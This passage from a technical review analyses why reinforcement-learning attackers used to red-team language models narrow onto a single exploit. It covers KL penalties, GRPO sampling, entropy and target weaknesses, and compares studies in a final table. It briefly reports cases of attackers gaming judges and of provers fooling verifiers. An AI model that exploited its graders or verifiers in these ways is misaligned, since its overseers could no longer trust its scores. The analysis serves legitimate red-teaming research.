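| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 1.0% |

A ten-point advantage barely changes the proportions of exploits at β = 1, but at β = 0.01 it largely determines which exploit the best policy uses. When the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 at every β, so the best policy keeps the starting proportions, and an exploit that the starting model rarely used stays rare.

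The calculation assumes that all attacks using the same exploit succeed equally often. If they don't, an exploit's share depends mostly on its most successful attacks. Suppose every attack using exploit A succeeds 60 per cent of the time, while half of those using exploit B succeed 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent. B's average success rate is lower than A's, at 50 per cent, but if A and B start out equally likely, B makes up 91 per cent of the attacks at β = 0.1, nearly all of them from its more successful half. The objective can therefore reduce the variety of attacks within an exploit as well as the variety of exploits. This may explain the run in which Tava found a more even mix of strategies but more similar attacks within each.

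### Whether the penalty prevents collapse

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing collapse. They point out that without it, the best policy produces only the outputs with the highest reward, even with perfect exploration. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that common settings make a concentrated policy the correct solution.

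The disagreement is mostly about the size of the weight β. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low value. With that β, if two attacks start out equally likely and one succeeds one percentage point more often, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other. The weaker attack's probability never reaches zero, as Juneja and colleagues point out, but a probability that small does little to prevent collapse.

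GX-Chen and colleagues also use the formula to design a remedy. They raise the reward of good outputs that the starting model seldom writes, until the best policy gives all good outputs the same probability. An output that is 100 times rarer than another needs an extra reward of β · log 100, which is 0.46 at β = 0.1. They report more diversity with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. They did not try the method on attackers. There it would equalise the probabilities of individual texts, so an exploit that can be worded in many ways would still be more likely than one with few wordings.

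### The objective in the attacker experiments

Perez and colleagues' questions to Gopher fit the formula well. Their penalty weight α corresponds to a β of α / (1 − α). With their reward, the best policy would raise the probability of a question whose reply scores 0.99, relative to one whose reply scores 0.5, by a factor of about 350 at α = 0.4, 1,400 at 0.35 and 9,200 at 0.3.

If one question in a thousand at the start belonged to a theme with the higher score, and all the others had the lower score, that theme would make up 26, 59 and 90 per cent of the questions at these three weights. A small change in the weight can therefore take a theme from a minority to a large majority. This effect, rather than chance, may explain the jump in repetition between the first two weights, but the researchers did only one run at each weight, which is too few to tell.

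The best evidence for this explanation comes from experiments that changed the reward. Adding novelty terms restored most of the measured variety against GPT-2, and Beutel and colleagues' reward for different styles restored part of it against GPT-4 Turbo. When Kwon and colleagues dropped the fluency factor, the number of distinct attacks increased, which supports the part of the formula that concerns starting probabilities.

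Two cases fit the formula less well. Casper and colleagues' attacker lost its variety without gaining any success. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, the policy often began with an exploit that the judge accepted less frequently than another. The formula describes where training would end if it reached the best policy, not the order in which the policy finds exploits.

Tava's runs may also have stopped well short of the best policy. With their penalty weight of 0.005, the best policy would almost always use the exploit with the ten-point advantage, but after 24 updates, 12 to 17 per cent of attacks still lacked the common opening. The formula applies only roughly to these runs because GRPO rescales the rewards.

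### Attacks that never appear

An attacker can't learn from an attack it doesn't write. Tava's attacker wrote 1,536 attacks before each update. If it used an exploit once in 10,000 attacks, the chance of that exploit appearing at least once would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1536 ≈ 0.14

or 14 per cent. If the exploit worked half the time, the chance of its earning any reward would be about 7 per cent. Each update also used at most 512 attacks, drawn at random from the 1,170 to 1,490 that carried any signal, so a single success had less than an even chance of being used.

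When other exploits succeed, training makes them more likely, and the missing exploit becomes rarer still because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Once it makes up only one attack in 100,000, its chance of appearing before the next update is 1.5 per cent. An exploit can disappear this way even if it would have been the best one available.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, analyse how early differences grow under GRPO. Their subject is language models that solve mathematics problems, but their result applies to any task with several successful outputs. If x₁ and x₂ both succeed, the expected change in the logarithm of their probability ratio after one update is

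η · A⁺ · K · ( π(x₁) − π(x₂) )

Here η is the learning rate, A⁺ the advantage that every success receives, and K the number of outputs sampled. The more common output appears more often in the batch, so the update reinforces it more often. With shares of 11 and 9 per cent, the difference in the formula is 0.02. With shares of 40 and 20 per cent, it is 0.20, so the gap widens ten times as fast if the other terms stay the same.

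Training can concentrate on one exploit even if two start out equally likely and equally good. In any one batch, the attacker will probably write a few more successful attacks with one than with the other. The update makes that exploit slightly more likely, which gives it a better chance of producing more successes in the next batch too.

Lochab and colleagues compare the way training concentrates on a few outputs to a Pólya urn, in which we draw a coloured ball, put it back and add another of the same colour. A few early draws can determine which colour ends up in the majority. In their small simulation, three outputs were correct and the rest were wrong. When the correct outputs started with equal probability, training still concentrated on one of them, and which one depended on chance.

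### Equal rewards and unequal outcomes

This result does not contradict the formula for the best policy, under which equally good exploits keep their starting proportions. The formula relies on the KL penalty to preserve those proportions, and Lochab and colleagues left the penalty out. Without it, any policy that always succeeds is equally good, however unevenly it spreads its attacks, so chance and the update rule determine where training ends.

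Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and claim that maximising expected reward makes collapse inevitable, even with equal rewards and no sampling noise. In their analysis, the logarithm of the ratio between outcomes i and j changes at the rate

pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the policy's average reward. If two outcomes have the same positive a, the more common one pulls ahead.

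"Inevitable" is too strong. First, as the policy succeeds more often, the average reward approaches the reward for success, so a approaches zero. Once every attack succeeds, the proportions stop changing, even if both exploits are still in use. Second, the factor p comes from the way ordinary policy-gradient training adjusts logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Natural policy gradient corrects for this conversion, which removes the factor, and equal rewards then cause no average drift.

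Natural policy gradient can also get stuck on a worse action. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) studies a choice between two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. If the algorithm subtracts a baseline of −1 from each reward, even the worse action counts as +1, so whichever action the policy samples becomes more likely. The policy then has a positive probability of choosing the worse action forever. By contrast, according to *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021), ordinary policy gradient is almost certain to reach the best action eventually.

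GRPO is less likely to settle on an exploit that never works, because it penalises failures in any group that also contains a success. But when two exploits both work, each can receive a positive advantage, much like the two actions with the negative baseline, and the one sampled more often is reinforced more.

Sinha and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence than their claim that collapse is inevitable. In a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions, a policy trained with GRPO ended up almost entirely in one region, even with an entropy bonus to encourage exploration. They then divided each reward by how often that outcome occurred in its group of sampled outputs. If 12 of 16 outputs reach one region and 4 reach another, a success in the first receives a third of the reward for a success in the second. With this change, the policy covered all four regions. In a four-dimensional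 grid, the improvement was much smaller.

Two other studies also changed which successes training favours. In *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), GRPO mostly reinforced correct solutions that were already likely. With an extra reward for unlikely ones, diversity fell at first and later recovered. Lochab and colleagues penalised the model for spreading probability unevenly among correct solutions, which raised diversity by up to 45 per cent on one measure. Neither study trained attackers. To apply Sinha and colleagues' method to attackers, researchers would first need a way to tell when two attacks use the same exploit.

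### Chance and repetition in the attacker experiments

Lyu and colleagues provide the best support for the sampling explanation. They found that initial exposure predicted which exploit the policy adopted first. In Casper and colleagues' work, two runs with the same settings also settled on different patterns, as we would expect if chance mattered.

Tava's co-trained run shows signs of a small lead growing. Over updates 2 to 6, 13.4 per cent of new attacks most resembled an earlier success, compared with the 9.3 per cent expected if resemblance had nothing to do with success. The most common opening appeared in only 7 to 16 per cent of attacks between updates 7 and 11, before it took over. It had a positive average advantage while it was spreading, but it also succeeded more often than the alternatives, so the run can't show whether it spread because of a lucky start or because it worked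 better.

Chance seems to affect which attacks an attacker settles on more than how much its range of attacks narrows. Across Tava's three earlier runs, the standard deviation in ADR fell from 0.30 over the first two updates to 0.03 over the last four, but the final mix of strategies still varied a good deal.

The ice-hockey experiment in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* is the clearest evidence against chance, because repeated runs kept finding the same two strategies. Random selection among equally good strategies would have produced more variety, so those two were probably easier to find or more rewarding than the other eight.

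### Falling entropy

The loss of randomness has a standard measure, entropy. For a model choosing its next token, a, it is

H = − Σ π(a) · log π(a)

Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely and zero when one token is certain. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* that entropy fell sharply early in training unless they took steps to preserve it. They trained eleven models and used three algorithms, with no KL penalty. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73 per cent and the models made 76 per cent of their eventual gain in performance.

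Across these runs, performance R followed the curve

R = −a · e^H + b

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. As entropy approaches zero, performance approaches a ceiling of b − a. Cui and colleagues conclude that the models were trading entropy for performance and would stop improving when they ran out of it.

They explain the fall with a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives the result in three steps. When the logits change slightly, entropy changes by approximately minus the covariance between each token's log-probability and the change in its logit. Ordinary policy gradient changes a token's logit by η · π(a) · A(a), where A(a) is the token's advantage. Substituting this gives

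ΔH ≈ −η · Cov( log π(a), π(a) · A(a) )

Suppose a model uses one opening 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent. If the common opening succeeds 62 per cent of the time and the rare one 52 per cent, their advantages are +0.02 and −0.08. The covariance is then 0.0071, and entropy falls by 0.0071η. With the success rates swapped, entropy rises by the same amount. Entropy therefore falls when the model's usual choice is also the better one, and Cui and colleagues found that the covariance was positive for most of training.

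Two methods test this account by limiting how far updates can change the tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov limits the change directly, while KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to those tokens. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to the code, once entropy had levelled off under ordinary GRPO, it was more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. KL-Cov also raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2.

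*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports entropy changes that contradict the covariance formula and depend on clipping, which the simple derivation leaves out. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of many training runs, found that Clip-Cov slowed collapse but did not always prevent it. In some of those runs, the model improved in useful ways while entropy was low.

### Entropy of wording and entropy of exploits

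An attacker's entropy has two parts. If every attack x uses exactly one exploit e, then

H(x) = H(e) + H(x | e)

The entropy of an attacker's output is the entropy of its choice of exploit plus the average entropy of the wording once it has chosen one. An attacker that uses a single exploit in 1,000 equally likely wordings has an entropy of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. One that uses ten exploits equally often, with a single wording for each, has an entropy of 2.3 nats. The first attacker has higher entropy but would reveal only one weakness.

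The entropy bonus in *Learning to Attack and Defend* directly tested whether preserving randomness among tokens is enough to preserve variety in strategy, and it was not. Entropy in the choice of strategy could still play a role, but none of the attacker experiments measured it.

Falling entropy is probably not a separate cause either. The covariance formula and Lochab and colleagues' formula for growing differences both use probabilities and advantages. In both, the policy concentrates because outputs that are already common and successful gain the most. The reward and the sampling start this concentration, and low entropy can then worsen it because a policy with little randomness rarely samples an alternative.

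### One easy weakness

The target determines how often each exploit succeeds. If one weakness is much easier to exploit than the rest, any attacker that follows success will tend towards it. How much easier it has to be depends on the KL penalty. For one of two equally likely exploits to take 99 per cent of the attacks at the best policy, its success rate must be higher by

β · log 99 ≈ 4.6 · β

At β = 0.01, the required lead is 4.6 percentage points, and at 0.001 it is less than half a point. At β = 0.3, it is more than 100 points, which no weakness can reach. With the low weights that researchers often use, a slight difference in how easy the weaknesses are to exploit is enough to make the attacker concentrate, even if the target has no glaring weakness.

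Several cases suggest that the target matters. The theme of misbehaving without consequences appeared in Gopher's conversations before any reinforcement learning. Bukharin and colleagues found different exploits in each of three reward models. In the first batch, Tava's successful attacks were already more alike than the full set of attacks, although this could be due to the judge rather than the chatbot.

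Attackers that face the same target don't always settle on the same exploit. In Tava's three newer runs, which all started from the same untrained chatbot, hypothetical framing reached 57 to 62 per cent of attacks in the co-trained run and 32 to 38 per cent in the run at half the learning rate. The attacker facing a frozen defender alternated between hypothetical framing and format changes. In Yun and colleagues' examples, two attackers settled on different topics against the same Qwen chatbot.

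The cross-tests also rule out the simplest version of this explanation, in which the target has only one weakness. After Gemma learned to refuse REINFORCE's single prompt, the two-stage attacker succeeded almost as often as before, so Gemma had other weaknesses that were not very hard to exploit.

### A defender that closes the alternatives

A learning defender could narrow an attacker's range of exploits by blocking the alternatives, or make a narrow attacker less successful by blocking its favourite exploit. A theorem from Lochab and colleagues quantifies the second effect. If there are m equally good outputs and an opponent can disable any s of them, a policy that spreads its output evenly keeps at least 1 − s/m of its success, and no other policy can guarantee as much. If the defender can block two of ten equally good exploits, an attacker that uses all ten evenly keeps 80 per cent of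 its success, while one that puts 90 per cent of its attacks into two exploits could be left with 10 per cent.

Ordinary training rewards an attacker only for fooling the current defender, not for being prepared for the next one. Concentrating on one exploit lowers the attacker's reward only after the defender has learned to block that exploit, which Tava's defender never did effectively.

The direct tests count against the idea that defenders cause the narrowing. Tava's attacker narrowed sooner when the defender was frozen, and Liu and colleagues found more varied tactics in self-play than in training against a fixed defender. But neither experiment included a defender that had blocked nearly every exploit, and a narrow attacker may not give a defender enough practice to learn to block that many.

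### The cases compared

In the table, "tested" means researchers changed the relevant factor or checked a specific prediction. "Consistent" means the result fits the explanation but would also fit others. "Conflicts" means the result counts against the explanation, at least as stated. A dash means the case provides no useful evidence.

| Case | Objective | On-policy sampling | Falling entropy | Target |
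|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to Gopher (Perez and colleagues) | Tested: lower KL weights brought more repetition | – | – | Consistent: the theme appeared before training |
| Attacks on GPT-2-xl and GPT-3 (Casper and colleagues) | Tested: severe repetition without the diversity term | Consistent: two runs settled on two patterns | – | Conflicts: the same target led to different patterns |
| Novelty rewards against GPT-2 (Zhao and colleagues) | Tested: most of the variety returned | – | – | Conflicts: one target allowed varied attacks |
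| Many goals (Beutel and colleagues) | Tested: a reward for different styles restored some variety | – | – | – |
| Attackers against GPT-4.1 (*Learning to Attack and Defend*) | Consistent | – | Tested, conflicts: higher token entropy left the strategy narrow | Consistent |
| Co-training (Tava) | Consistent: no run changed the reward | Consistent: a common opening spread quickly | – | Tested, conflicts: narrowing came sooner with a frozen defender |
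| Self-play (Liu and colleagues) | – | – | – | Tested, conflicts: a learning defender went with more varied tactics |
| Fake answers (Lyu and colleagues) | Conflicts: the most accepted type came first in only 6 of 12 runs | Tested: initial exposure predicted the first exploit in all 18 runs | – | Tested: blocking the favourite led to another exploit in two runs |
| Sneaky provers (Kirchner and colleagues) | – | – | – | Consistent: errors changed as the verifier was retrained |
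| Cross-tests (Lee, Yun, Kwon and their colleagues) | Tested by Kwon and colleagues: weaker ties to the starting model brought more distinct attacks | Consistent: pooling or replaying old attacks went with more variety | – | Conflicts: other weaknesses remained after training on a narrow attacker |
| Ice hockey (*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*) | Tested: withholding reward for known strategies revealed eight more | Conflicts: repeated runs found the same two strategies | – | Consistent: some strategies may be easier to find |
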